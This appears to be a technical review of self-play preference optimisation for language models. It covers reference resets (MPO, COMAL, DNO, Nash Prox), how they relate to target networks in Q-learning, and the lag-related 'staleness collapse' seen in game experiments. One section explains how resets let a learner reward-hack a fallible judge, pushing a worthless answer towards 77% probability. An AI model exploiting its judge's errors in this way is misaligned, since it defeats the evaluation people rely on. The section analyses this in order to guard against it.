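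|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.04 | × 0.96 |
| 0.5 | × 1.15 | × 0.87 |
| 0.1 | × 3.06 | × 0.33 |

A weaker anchor makes the frozen opponent much worse and the current opponent much better. But with a current opponent, each round requires solving a game instead of finding a best response to a fixed opponent, and that game gets harder to solve as λ falls.

INPO freezes the opponent, so it depends on the base reference for stability. If the base reference is at the equilibrium, the deviation shrinks only when λ exceeds (ω² − τ²)/(2τ). In rock, paper, scissors with τ = 0.01, λ must exceed about 4.2, over 400 times τ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the regularised equilibrium if λ grows as τt/2, where t is the number of rounds. On that schedule, λ would pass the rock, paper, scissors threshold after about 830 rounds.

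INPO's bound on the remaining distance after T rounds is 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)), where C is at least one, so it is at least four times as large as the bound for Nash-MD. It also holds only if there is a limit on how far the policy's log-probabilities can move from the base reference's. But INPO needs samples only from the current copy, which take much less computation to generate than samples from a geometric mixture.

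### Resetting on purpose

R-NaD (regularised Nash dynamics), Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) and COMAL use resets to reach the equilibrium of the original game, without the bias of a permanent penalty. In theory, all three freeze only the anchor and run the proximal-point loop behind Nash Prox without its permanent penalty. The payoff of each inner game is

P(π ≻ π′) − λ KL(π, π_k) + λ KL(π′, π_k),

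and its equilibrium becomes the next anchor.

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) is one way to solve the inner game. It is mirror descent with a fixed anchor, called the magnet. At every step, the learner improves against its current self and is penalised for distance from both the magnet and its previous policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* restates the main guarantee that, if the step size η is small enough, each step divides the KL distance to the regularised equilibrium by at least 1 + ηλ. At λ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the distance halves within about 70 steps.

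One step of MMD has the same formula as one exact round of INPO, with the base reference as the magnet and 1/η as the weight on the previous policy. Because the magnet stays fixed, MMD alone always converges to the regularised equilibrium. A stronger magnet speeds up convergence but increases the bias, which the resets are meant to remove.

R-NaD includes the penalty in the payoff by subtracting λ log(π/π_k) for the player's own choice and adding the same term for the opponent's. Training continues until the learner is near the equilibrium of this altered game, and the resulting policy becomes the next π_k. DeepNash applied this procedure to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, using neural networks that solve each altered game only approximately. Its success shows that resets can work in a very large game, although language-model training relies on a fallible judge instead of rules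 that determine the winner exactly.

COMAL resets the reference policy when the inner game yields no further progress. *COMAL* proves that the KL distance from an equilibrium to the current policy never rises from one reset to the next, and that the policies converge to an equilibrium in the last iterate. The result holds for any positive λ, which can vary between rounds and need not shrink towards zero.

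The choice of λ still affects how much computation is needed. In rock, paper, scissors under the linear model, reducing the deviation to less than 1% of its starting value takes five resets at λ = 0.1 and 116 at λ = 1. For the inner game, *COMAL* proves steady convergence by mirror descent for step sizes up to λ/(λ² + 0.5), so a weak anchor (small λ) requires very short steps.

The theorem in *COMAL* assumes exact inner solutions and an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every answer the starting model can write. The second assumption fails if any of those answers loses to the equilibrium policy more than half the time, because such an answer has zero probability at equilibrium. A language model can write such answers, since it gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* needs only a starting policy that gives every answer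 some probability, and proves that each exact inner equilibrium is strictly closer to the set of equilibria than the previous one.

MPO resets its reference model after a fixed number of steps because it is hard to tell during training when the learner has reached the inner equilibrium. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* claims a linear rate of convergence, but only for the inner game. For the sequence of resets, it proves convergence in the limit, without a rate.

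The practical version of MPO also departs from the theory by freezing the opponent together with the anchor, so that it stores only one extra model. If each round ran to completion, its exact update would be the same as that of SPPO and DNO. In the linear model, freezing the opponent makes the deviation grow at every reset instead of shrinking, however long the round is. The convergence theorem therefore does not apply to the algorithm that produced the reported results.

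*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the learner has only sampled answers, the regret of standard iterative methods (their accumulated shortfall during learning) can grow exponentially in the inverse of the KL weight τ. This may be because the ratio of two answers' probabilities can be up to e^(1/τ) times as large at the equilibrium as under the base reference. That factor is 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01. An answer that would be common at the equilibrium may therefore never be sampled, in which case it cannot be rewarded. Nan and colleagues add deliberate exploration to the method instead of relying on policy updates to find such answers.

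### Language-model tests of deliberate resets

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* first tested MPO on safety, training Gemma-2B for three rounds with λ = 0.2. A separate model scored the answers for harmfulness, with lower scores meaning safer answers. GPT-4o also compared the answers with those of the starting model.

| Model | Harm score, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Harm score, HH-Harmless prompts | GPT-4o: wins / losses |
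|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.4 | 11.3 | – |
| Round 1 | −3.8 | 4.9 | 51.8% / 21.7% |
| Round 2 | −9.0 | −0.9 | 69.9% / 10.8% |
| Round 3 | −11.4 | −3.9 | 79.5% / 9.6% |
| No self-play, same prompts | −4.2 | 6.4 | 30.1% / 15.7% |

Training without self-play used as many prompts as all three rounds together. It did slightly better than the first round on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, but worse on the HH-Harmless prompts and in GPT-4o's comparisons. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* attributes the poor result to overfitting to one opponent. Reference resets could also explain part of the gap to the third round, since they weaken the penalty. If the reward doesn't change, three rounds solved exactly at λ = 0.2 are equivalent to one round at λ = 0.067.

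The same objection applies to an ablation in which the reference stayed fixed and the model did clearly worse. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* presents this result as evidence for resetting the reference to reach the original equilibrium. A fixed reference with a third of the penalty weight would be a fairer comparison, because it would give the model the same overall freedom to move away from its starting point without any resets.

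The GPT-4o percentages correspond to a test of 83 questions. On a test of that size, a win rate near 80% has a standard error of more than four percentage points, so the gain from the second round to the third could be noise. The improvement over the starting model is much too large to be noise.

A variant called MPO-RT puts the penalty into the reward, as R-NaD does. In theory it is equivalent to MPO apart from a change of step size, but it reached a harm score of only −4.8 after three rounds. It also used a penalty weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2, so the result can't be attributed to the form of the penalty alone.

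Gains in general ability were smaller. After four rounds with Llama-3-8B and λ = 0.3, the average over six difficult benchmarks rose from 33.2 to just under 34, with about three quarters of the gain coming in the first round. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions like those users ask, scores rose in each round and ended above those of ordinary RLHF and iterated DPO.

The test in *COMAL* ran much longer, training Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 rounds of about 10,000 prompts each, or seven passes through the dataset. INPO was the inner solver, and an 8-billion-parameter preference model was the judge. INPO's progress had flattened by the end of the second pass, so COMAL started from that checkpoint and reset the reference. COMAL continued to improve until the sixth pass, while both INPO runs declined after the fifth.

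COMAL's best model beat INPO's best model on 51.3% of the test instructions when INPO used a small penalty, and on 55.2% when it used a larger one. With 805 instructions, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so 51.3% is indistinguishable from a tie. *COMAL* reports a clearer advantage for the final models, which fits its claim of greater stability.

The total penalty weight, λ + τ, also rose from 0.002 to 0.01 when the reference was reset. This makes the exact update five times smaller, which could by itself explain the extra stability. The reset removed only a slight pull toward the base reference, since INPO gave that reference a third of the total weight, or about 0.0007. A run with the larger weight and no reset at the third pass would have separated the two effects. The same preference model judged both training and testing, so the test could not detect overfitting to that model's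 mistakes.

### When the base reference should stay

These methods train the policy towards an equilibrium under the judge's verdicts. People might prefer a different policy, because the judge is a preference model and is less reliable on answers unlike its training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the two anchors in INPO separate purposes. The previous policy keeps the updates stable, and the base reference helps prevent reward hacking, where the learner exploits the judge's errors.

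Resetting the reference amplifies the judge's errors as fast as its correct judgements. Suppose the base reference gives a particular worthless answer one time in a million, and the judge mistakenly scores that answer 0.3 above all the others. With τ = 0.1 and a fixed reference, training raises the answer's probability to about 20 in a million and then stops. With a reset after every round, the probability reaches 0.8% after three rounds, 14% after four and 77% after five.

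A developer could cause the same damage by choosing a small τ at the start. But with resets, each additional round weakens the penalty, even if no one intended this. A run that was safe after three rounds may be unsafe after six, and developers can't rely on the distance from the latest copy to detect the problem, because that distance can stay small throughout.

Growing answer length can be a warning sign. In the *COMAL* experiment, iterated IPO had no penalty for moving away from the base reference. It improved fastest at first, but after one pass through the data its answers rapidly grew longer and it fell behind. INPO had such a penalty and also declined eventually, though its penalty was very weak.

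The case for resets is therefore stronger when the rules decide who wins, as in Stratego, because a permanent penalty then only adds bias. With a learned judge, some of that bias is useful because it limits how far the learner can exploit the judge's errors. A developer can keep the base reference at a small weight and use the periodic copy for stability, as INPO and Nash Prox do, or collect new human comparisons on the learner's recent answers before each reset.

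### An independent test of DNO

DNO resets its reference every round and keeps no base reference. Its published results came from one starting model. Tsai and colleagues re-implemented it from the published description and ran three rounds on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. GPT-4o wrote one answer to each prompt and rated it along with five from the model. The table gives the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the average answer length in characters.

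| Rounds | Llama win rate | Llama length | Mistral win rate | Mistral length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 2,424 |
| 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 5,365 |
| 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |

Both models improved in every round, but GPT-4o was the teacher during training and both the opponent and the judge in the test. Part of the gain may come from the models answering more like GPT-4o, since language-model judges tend to favour answers that resemble their own. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

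Results were less steady with other teachers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the teacher, the smaller Llama model reached 40.0% after two rounds and 40.1% after three. With Mistral Large, the Mistral model scored 16.4%, 14.3% and 16.3% in successive rounds, so nearly all the gain came from the first round. GPT-4o remained the judge in these tests, so they reduce the overlap between teacher and judge but do not remove it.

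DNO makes the change between rounds less abrupt by replaying old data. In each round, Tsai and colleagues added up to 30% of the preference pairs from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before that, without rating them again. This keeps some answers from earlier copies in the training data after the opponent and anchor have changed.

Without the replay, the final Llama score fell to 35.0%, compared with 44.9% for a run that kept the replay and also started from a supervised fine-tuned model. The loss was 9.9 points, and it was 18.9 points against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a model that no longer sees the earlier pairs returns to behaviour that training had already penalised. That would resemble the cycling in rock, paper, scissors, but they measured only overall scores. Replay also adds training data, which could account for some of the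 difference.

The other ablations changed how the preference pairs were built, and each was compared with a separate run of full DNO that scored 43.9%. Removing GPT-4o's answers lowered the score by 6.9 points. Always treating those answers as the winners, much as SPIN treats human answers, lowered it by 8.7 points, and accepting only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won lowered it by 5.9. Varying the number of sampled answers per prompt from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points, which could easily be noise because each setting was run only once.

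## How far the comparison with target networks holds

Deep reinforcement learning used periodic copies and moving averages, called target networks, before preference optimisation did. Tiapkin and colleagues cite this precedent for the moving average in Nash Prox, and Zhang and Ba liken their moving anchor to a target network. The precedent helps with practical questions such as how to update a copy, but it is a poor guide to which part of self-play should lag, because a target network serves a different purpose from an opponent or an anchor.

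### A label that moves with the learner

Q-learning trains an agent that passes through a series of situations, called states, and collects rewards. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. A reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times its face value, where the discount γ is a number below one. After each action, the agent observes a reward r and the next state s′, and computes the label

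y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

It then adjusts its parameters to bring Q(s, a) closer to y, as in ordinary regression. But y depends on the same parameters, so each adjustment also changes y. Learning from one's own later estimates is called bootstrapping.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN computes its training labels from a periodically updated copy of the network. A reimplementation in the online text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* replaces the copy every 10,000 steps.

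*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) adapted the method to continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Its algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), has an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates Q. DDPG computes labels from moving averages of both networks, with ρ = 0.001. The critic trained consistently without diverging only when the labels used averages of both.

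According to Lillicrap and colleagues, slowly changing labels bring the problem closer to supervised learning, where the labels are fixed. They acknowledge that the copy also delays the spread of new value estimates. When values are stored in a table, each periodic copy passes information about a reward back by only one action. A reward 50 actions ahead would take about 50 copies to reach the present state, or half a million steps at K = 10,000.

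In their experiments the benefit far outweighed this drawback. They ran DDPG with and without target networks on 27 tasks, five times each, and the average score was higher with target networks on 26 of the tasks. Scores on all but one task were normalised so that random actions score 0 and a planning algorithm scores 1. Across those normalised tasks, the average was 0.72 with target networks and 0.22 without. The best runs on each task were closer, averaging 1.08 with target networks and 0.86 without, so training without them could succeed but was much less reliable.

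### When freezing the label does not help

A frozen label makes each regression easier, but the sequence of regressions can still diverge. Suppose a single parameter w sets the values of two states, with state A worth w and state B worth 2w. A always leads to B and there are no rewards, so the correct value of w is zero. If training uses only the transition from A to B, the label for A is 2γw, and a step of size η changes w to

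w + η(2γw − w) = [1 + η(2γ − 1)] w.

This moves w away from zero whenever γ is above one half.

Now compute the label from a frozen copy w̄ and train until the regression is complete. The label stays at 2γw̄, so training ends at

w = 2γw̄.

The next copy starts from this value. At γ = 0.99, each round multiplies w by 1.98, so after ten rounds w is more than 900 times its starting value, even though every regression ended with zero error. A moving average diverges at the same threshold, but more slowly. With ρ = 0.001 and a learner that fits each label quickly, w doubles about every 700 steps.

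The choice of training data contributes to the failure. Suppose B ends the episode, so its label is zero, and training uses both states equally often. The best fit is then w = 0.4γw̄, and the error shrinks with every copy. An agent that learned only from its own complete episodes would visit both states equally often. DQN and DDPG instead train on stored experience from earlier versions of the agent, which may contain states in different proportions than the current agent would encounter.

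In other cases, freezing the label cures the instability. Suppose the estimated values of states A, B and C are a, a + b and 4b, and that A and B both lead to C without reward. Training uses the transitions from A and B equally often, with γ = 0.99. If the label changes at every step, a and b spiral away from zero, however small the steps. When the label is too high, each step raises both a and b, and the increase in b raises the label further. If a frozen copy supplies the label, the completed regression sets a equal to the label and b to zero. The next label is therefore zero, and the next fit sets both a and b to zero.

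A target network gives the regression time to finish. Convergence also requires the completed fits to approach the right answer, which a target network cannot ensure.

### Conditions under which target networks converge

Theorists have therefore added further conditions. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, study the "deadly triad" of bootstrapping, function approximation (using shared parameters instead of a separate entry for each value) and off-policy data (data from a different policy from the one being learned about). They add ridge regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters. They also limit the size of the learner's parameters before they enter the moving average, and separately limit the size of the average itself.

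With these additions, several algorithms that would otherwise diverge provably converge, including a form of Q-learning in which the policy that collects the data can keep changing. The proofs cover linear models, in which each value is a weighted sum of fixed features. The algorithms converge to the solution of the regularised problem, which generally differs from the solution of the original problem.

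The one-parameter example shows what the penalty contributes. With a ridge penalty of weight c, the completed fit becomes

w = 2γw̄ / (1 + c),

which shrinks towards zero once c exceeds 2γ − 1, or 0.98 at γ = 0.99. The same threshold applies without any copy if the steps are short. In this example, the penalty alone makes training stable, and the copy adds nothing. DDPG also had such a penalty, with a weight of 0.01 on the critic's parameters, but its networks are not linear, so the theorem does not apply to it.

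*Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (2024) instead combines a target network with a linear model that has more parameters than data points. The combination converges under conditions where neither has a guarantee on its own. In the one-parameter example, giving B its own parameter would remove the problem, because fitting A would no longer raise the value of B.

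The guarantee allows large errors. With full coverage of the states and accurate knowledge of the transitions, the error is at most 2/(1 − γ) times that of the best linear estimate, or 200 times at γ = 0.99.

Target networks remain in use. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses DDPG to train a simulated underwater vehicle to follow pipelines, with slowly updated copies of both the actor and the critic. The averaging rate is ρ = 0.005, five times the rate in the original DDPG.

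### What carries over to self-play

SPPO comes closest to Q-learning with a periodically copied target network, because each round is a regression onto fixed targets. COMAL and the theoretical form of Nash Prox also keep a copy fixed, but their subproblems are games rather than regressions. As in Q-learning, solving each subproblem well does not guarantee that the sequence of solutions converges.

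Like a target network, a slowly updated opponent or reference model can be either a periodic copy or a moving average. A periodic copy is a model that training produced, while a moving average is a new combination of parameters that might work badly. Zhang and Ba point to research showing that networks with a common starting point can often be joined by a path of working networks, which partly explains why averaging succeeds.

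They also attribute the moving average to DQN, although DQN periodically copied the weights to its target network. The precedent for averaging is DDPG, where Lillicrap and colleagues describe the "soft" update as a change from copying the weights directly.

Updating too slowly delays learning in both fields. A slow target network delays the spread of information about distant rewards, and a slow anchor keeps the learner close to an older policy.

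### Labels, payoffs and penalties

The roles differ in what the copy supplies to training.

| Role of the copy | What it supplies | Where the learner settles if the copy stays frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Target network | Part of the regression label | The best fit to the frozen labels |
| Opponent | Answers for the learner to beat | A best response to the copy |
| Anchor | A penalty for moving away | The equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty |

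A target network passes its errors into the label. Taking the maximum over actions makes this worse, because it favours actions whose values the network has overestimated. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver show in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) that this upward bias appears even when the errors average zero. If ten actions have the same true value and their errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.82 on average.

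Double DQN also uses the target network to reduce overestimation bias. The current network chooses the next action, and the target network estimates its value. The two networks are not fully independent, however, because the target network is an older version of the current one.

Self-play does not have this problem. The opponent only supplies answers, which the judge compares with the learner's. However weak or outdated the opponent is, the verdicts contain none of its estimates. The judge can make mistakes, but updating the opponent more slowly neither causes nor removes them.

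### Best responses that never settle

The difference in dynamics is clearest when the learner responds fully to a frozen opponent. In rock, paper, scissors with no KL penalty, the best response to the earlier policy, which plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, is always to play paper. If that policy becomes the next opponent, the best response is always scissors, then always rock, then paper again, and the cycle repeats forever. From scissors onward, each new policy beats its predecessor in every game, yet its exploitability stays at ½, the highest possible value.

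As in the one-parameter example, the learner solves every frozen problem exactly, but the sequence still fails to converge. In that example, w keeps growing in the same direction. The policy's probabilities cannot grow without limit, so it jumps from one answer to the next instead. The average of any three successive responses is exactly the equilibrium, whereas the average of successive values of w still grows.

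A KL penalty towards the uniform policy makes the responses less extreme. In the linear model, a full response deviates 0.289/τ times as much as the opponent, so training with periodic copies converges only if τ is above 0.289. A slow average can converge with a much smaller τ, as in smoothed fictitious play. At τ = 0.01, it converges if ρ is below about 0.0024 and the learner responds fully before every update of the average.

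The next table gives the conditions for convergence near the solution, assuming that the learner takes short steps.

| Source of the label or opponent | One-parameter label example | Rock, paper, scissors with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current learner | γ below ½ | Any positive τ |
| Periodic copy, each round solved fully | γ below ½ | τ above 0.289 |
| Moving average | γ below ½ | Any positive τ, if the average is slow enough |

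In the label example, the type of copy doesn't affect whether training converges. In the game, the current learner is always a safe opponent under these assumptions, and using a copy can only add conditions for convergence. Rotation also occurs in some Q-learning problems, as the example with three states shows. There it came from how gradient steps adjusted the parameters, and completing the regression removed it. In rock, paper, scissors, the full best response itself rotates, so completing the optimisation makes the problem worse.

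### A closer precedent for the slow anchor

DDPG slows both networks used to compute its label. A direct translation to self-play would slow the opponent, because the opponent's answers determine the learner's payoff. In the linear model, however, slowing the opponent can destabilise training. A slow anchor is safer, but it has no counterpart in the Q-learning label.

The trust region, a limit on how far a policy can move in one update, is a closer precedent than the target network. Lillicrap and colleagues describe trust region policy optimisation as a separate approach that keeps each new policy close to the existing one and does not need to learn action values. Zhang and Ba trace the KL penalty in reinforcement learning to the same idea.

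EMA Policy Gradient and Nash Prox both invoke target networks, but they use their moving averages as anchors, which is closer to a trust region. The comparison by Tiapkin and colleagues in a synthetic preference game supports choosing a moving average over a periodic copy more directly than the success of DQN or DDPG does.

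## How slow is too slow

If the anchor follows the learner closely, the penalty for moving away from it stays close to zero and has no damping effect. If the anchor barely moves, the penalty holds the learner near a policy from early in training. Both extremes occur in the linear model of rock, paper, scissors. The next table gives the time the deviation from equilibrium takes to halve, using a current opponent and a moving-average anchor of weight λ = 0.1.

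| Rate ρ of the anchor | Time by which the anchor trails (1/ρ) | Time for the deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 115 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 77 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 776 |

Convergence is fastest when ρ equals λ, as long as λ is below half the speed of rotation. The anchor then trails by 10 units of time, a little under half of one circuit, which takes about 22.

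In this model, a very slow anchor only delays convergence. With neural networks, a strong pull towards an outdated anchor can also lead the learner to an exploitable policy, a failure called staleness collapse. Comparing experiments on this failure requires a common measure of slowness.

### Mean and peak lag

Lag is the average age of the parameters in a slow copy. Once a moving average has run long enough, its lag stays at (1 − ρ)/ρ steps, so the mean and peak lag are the same. At ρ = 0.01, both are 99 steps.

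If a periodic copy is reset every K steps, its lag rises from zero just after a reset to a peak of K − 1 just before the next one, with a mean of (K − 1)/2. For K = 200, the mean lag is 99.5 and the peak is 199. A periodic copy has the same mean lag as a moving average if K = 2/ρ − 1, and the same peak lag if K = 1/ρ. For ρ = 0.01, those periods are 199 and 100 steps.

Nash Prox lowers its averaging rate during training, using ρ = 1/(ct + 1) at step t. Each update makes the existing average one step older and then replaces a fraction ρ of it with parameters of age zero. The lag L therefore follows

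L_{t+1} = (1 − ρ)(L_t + 1).

For large t, 1 − ρ is about 1 − 1/(ct). Suppose that the lag grows in proportion to the number of steps, so that L_t = at. Substituting this and dropping terms that vanish for large t gives

at + a = at + 1 − a/c, so a = c/(1 + c).

At c = 0.3, the lag is about 23% of the steps taken so far, compared with 9% at c = 0.1, the value used in the language-model run.

| Scheme | Setting | Mean lag | Peak lag |
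|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | ρ = 0.01 | 99 | 99 |
| Periodic copy | K = 100 | 49.5 | 99 |
| Periodic copy | K = 200 | 99.5 | 199 |
| Nash-EMA-PG, faster average | ρ = 0.001 | 999 | 999 |
| Nash-EMA-PG, slower average | ρ = 0.0005 | 1,999 | 1,999 |
| Nash Prox, synthetic game | c = 0.3, 10,000 steps | about 1,150 | about 2,310 |
| Nash Prox, language model | c = 0.1, 2,505 steps | about 114 | about 228 |

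The values for Nash-EMA-PG leave out the start of training, when the lag is still growing. The summarisation experiment ran for 10,000 steps, so its two averaged opponents trailed the learner by a tenth and a fifth of the run. The slower opponent produced the weaker learner. The parameter sweep also included ρ = 0.0001, whose full lag of 9,999 steps is almost as long as the run. By the last step, the lag would have reached only about 6,300 steps, and the starting parameters would still have made up 37% of the average.

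The distance between the learner and its anchor depends on how fast the learner moves as well as on the lag, which measures only the anchor's age. In the Nash Prox language-model run, the learning rate fell linearly after a short warm-up while the lag grew. If the length of each update is proportional to the learning rate, the distance peaks about halfway through the run and then shrinks. A growing lag is therefore less risky with a falling learning rate than with a constant one.

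### Staleness collapse in the Coin Game

Savcı attributes the collapse to the anchor's lag combined with the learner's speed. If the learner moves a distance D at each step, an anchor with lag ℓ trails it by about ℓD, and the penalty pulls the learner back with a force of about λℓD. When this force exceeds the push from the game, the learner moves back towards the outdated policy.

This explanation treats D as given, although a stronger pull also slows the learner. The formula that Zhang and Ba use for the gap implies that, under a constant gradient from the game, the pull settles just below the gradient however long the lag is. The pull can exceed the gradient only if the gradient weakens or changes direction before the anchor catches up, and in a cyclic game the gradient does change direction.

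To measure the effect, Savcı ran a sweep on the Coin Game. GARIP used a moving-average anchor at six averaging rates, and R-NaD used a periodic copy with four reset periods. Savcı ran each setting ten times at each of four penalty weights (λ = 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2), for 40 runs per setting. A run counted as collapsed if an opponent newly trained to exploit its policy earned an average return above zero. Plain self-play averaged −1.7 on the same measure, so a collapsed run was more exploitable than the average run with no anchor.

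| Peak lag | Moving average | Collapsed | Periodic copy | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | ρ = 0.01 | 0% | K = 100 | 0% |
| 199 | ρ = 0.005 | 25% | K = 200 | 25% |
| 399 | ρ = 0.0025 | 50% | K = 400 | 47% |
| 799 | ρ = 0.00125 | 75% | K = 800 | 55% |

Runs with faster averages than those in the table almost never collapsed. None of the 40 runs collapsed at ρ = 0.02, and one did at ρ = 0.05. Savcı attributes that collapse to an anchor that tracked the learner too closely.

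The moving average's collapse rates rise in exact quarters, and the sweep had four penalty weights. In separate runs with λ = 0.5, 1 and 2, the rates were 33%, 67% and 100% at the three slowest settings. Both patterns would result if every seed collapsed when λ times the lag reached about 400 and none did at 200. This supports Savcı's formula, in which the pull depends on the product of penalty weight and lag. With such a threshold, an anchor with twice the lag would be equally safe at half the penalty weight.

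It also means the 40 runs at each setting are less informative than they appear. If the penalty weight determines the outcome, ten seeds at one weight are close to a single observation, and confidence intervals that treat the runs as independent are too narrow.

Another difference is that GARIP's runs also used an averaged opponent, while R-NaD's used the current one. A lagging opponent is destabilising in the linear model, so it could have contributed to GARIP's collapses. It can't be the whole explanation, because R-NaD collapsed at similar rates.

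### Why a constant lag has the lowest peak

At the same mean lag of about 99 steps, ten of the 40 periodic-copy runs collapsed, but none of the 40 moving-average runs did. Savcı concludes that collapse depends on the peak lag, which is twice as long for the periodic copy.

If that is right, the best anchors among weighted averages of past parameters with non-negative weights are those with a constant lag. The peak lag is always at least as large as the mean lag, and the two are equal only when the lag is constant, so a constant lag gives the lowest peak for a given mean. A moving average with a fixed rate has a constant lag once it has settled.

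A copy of the learner from exactly 99 steps earlier also has a constant lag, but using one at every step would require storing every model from the last 99 steps, whereas a moving average requires storing only one. The argument also does not favour the uniform average over all past policies in GARIP's matrix-game version, because that average's lag grows throughout training. That version still avoids staleness collapse, which Savcı attributes to its learner slowing down as it approaches equilibrium.

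The evidence that peak lag matters is limited to a few settings. Periodic copies with K = 200 and K = 400 collapsed about as often as moving averages with the same peak lag, and more often than those with the same mean lag. But at K = 800 the collapse rate was 55%, closer to the 50% for the moving average with the same mean lag than to the 75% for the one with the same peak lag. Savcı treats the moving average with the 75% rate as an outlier because its lag is always long, while the periodic copy reaches its peak only briefly. That explanation suggests that time spent at a long lag matters as well as the peak.

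Over the full grids, 25.4% of the moving-average runs and 31.9% of the periodic-copy runs collapsed. The 95% confidence intervals (20.3% to 31.3% and 25.2% to 39.4%) overlap, and Savcı calls the two rates statistically indistinguishable. The collapse rates depend heavily on which settings the grids contain. The moving average's collapse rate is 37.5% if we keep only the four averaging rates that match the reset periods in peak lag, and 18.8% if we keep only the four that match in mean lag. Savcı reports that an earlier draft gave a figure of 7% because its grid stopped before the slow averaging rates at which collapse occurs.

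The methods also tied at their default settings of λ = 0.5, ρ = 0.01 and K = 200. Across all four combinations of opponent and anchor, the new opponent's average return ranged from −12.3 to −11.1, with a standard deviation between seeds of about 1.5. The moving average's advantage is therefore a wider margin for error when a developer chooses a large penalty weight, and a shorter reset period provides the same margin.

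Savcı also tried the lag-corrected moving average as an anchor, with 18 runs at each averaging rate. The correction reduced the collapse rate from 67% to zero at ρ = 0.0025 and from 33% to zero at ρ = 0.005. At ρ = 0.05, where the lag was already short, two runs collapsed with the correction, compared with none without it. At ρ = 0.00125, 56% of the corrected runs still collapsed. The corrected average has no lag behind a learner that moves steadily in one direction, so average age alone can't explain those failures.

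### Poker and board games

Savcı repeated the comparison in smaller games where exploitability can be computed exactly. On a grid of 25 settings for matrix games, 56% of GARIP's settings converged and 20% of R-NaD's did. However, the grids varied different parameters, so these percentages depend on the ranges Savcı chose.

In Leduc hold'em, a simplified form of poker, R-NaD's exploitability rose from 0.24 at the smallest penalty weight and reset period to 2.01 at the largest. At default settings it was 0.227, compared with 0.074 for GARIP and 0.741 for plain self-play. The default results are for the average strategy, so they are weak evidence about the last policy. Savcı did not tune R-NaD for poker and expects that tuning would close much of the gap.

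The board games test whether an anchor helps only where plain self-play cycles. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, the new opponent's win rate against plain self-play fell from 52% after 250 updates to 35% after 500 and 28% after 1,000, so training was evidently converging without an anchor. In the final comparison, the anchor only weakened play. The new opponent won 25% of its games against plain self-play, 43% against GARIP, 52% against R-NaD and 87% against a policy with a fixed anchor. Plain self-play also beat GARIP by 59% to 40% and R-NaD by 67% to 32%, over 2,048 games each.

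In Connect Four and Othello, where moving anchors helped, plain self-play remained easy to exploit throughout training. The new opponent's win rate fell only from 90% to 82% in Connect Four and from 97% to 93% in Othello. Savcı takes the nearly flat curves as a sign of cycling, but slow learning could produce the same curves. Matches between checkpoints from different stages of training would have tested for cycling more directly. In Hex, the new opponent won at least 89% of its games against every method even after 10,000 updates, so that game provides no useful comparison between methods.

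None of these experiments used language models. The threshold of about 400 for λ times the lag depends on the learning rate, the scale of the rewards and the shape of the game, so developers can't carry it over to preference optimisation. Savcı also tested R-NaD only with a constant penalty weight and reset period, whereas DeepNash adjusted its regularisation on a schedule.

### Averaging rates in Nash Prox

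Tiapkin and colleagues compared hard and soft updates of the anchor in their synthetic preference game, using a fixed learning rate. The hard updates copied the learner every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, and the soft updates used ρ = 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. Overall, soft updates led to lower regularised exploitability.

Each hard update was paired with a soft update that had the same peak lag of 9, 99 or 999 steps. The soft updates performed better, so peak lag alone does not determine performance. They also had twice the mean lag, so their advantage could come from stronger damping as well as from smoother changes. A comparison at equal mean lag would help to separate these explanations.

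Tiapkin and colleagues tested the decreasing rates on the same game, with c = 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. They found that these rates performed about as well as the best constant rate and were less sensitive to the choice of setting. This difference in sensitivity may come partly from the ranges tested. By the end of training, the decreasing rates had lags of about 290, 910 and 2,310 steps, so the longest was eight times the shortest. The constant rates had lags of 9, 99 and 999 steps, a factor of 111.

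For the language model, the search covered the same three values of c, which correspond to final lags of about 73, 228 and 578 steps. The best configuration used the middle value. Tiapkin and colleagues chose c together with the learning rate and penalty weight and published only the winning combination, so the result is compatible with a trade-off between too little and too much lag but does not show how much the averaging rate mattered.

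### Synchronising a language model every few updates

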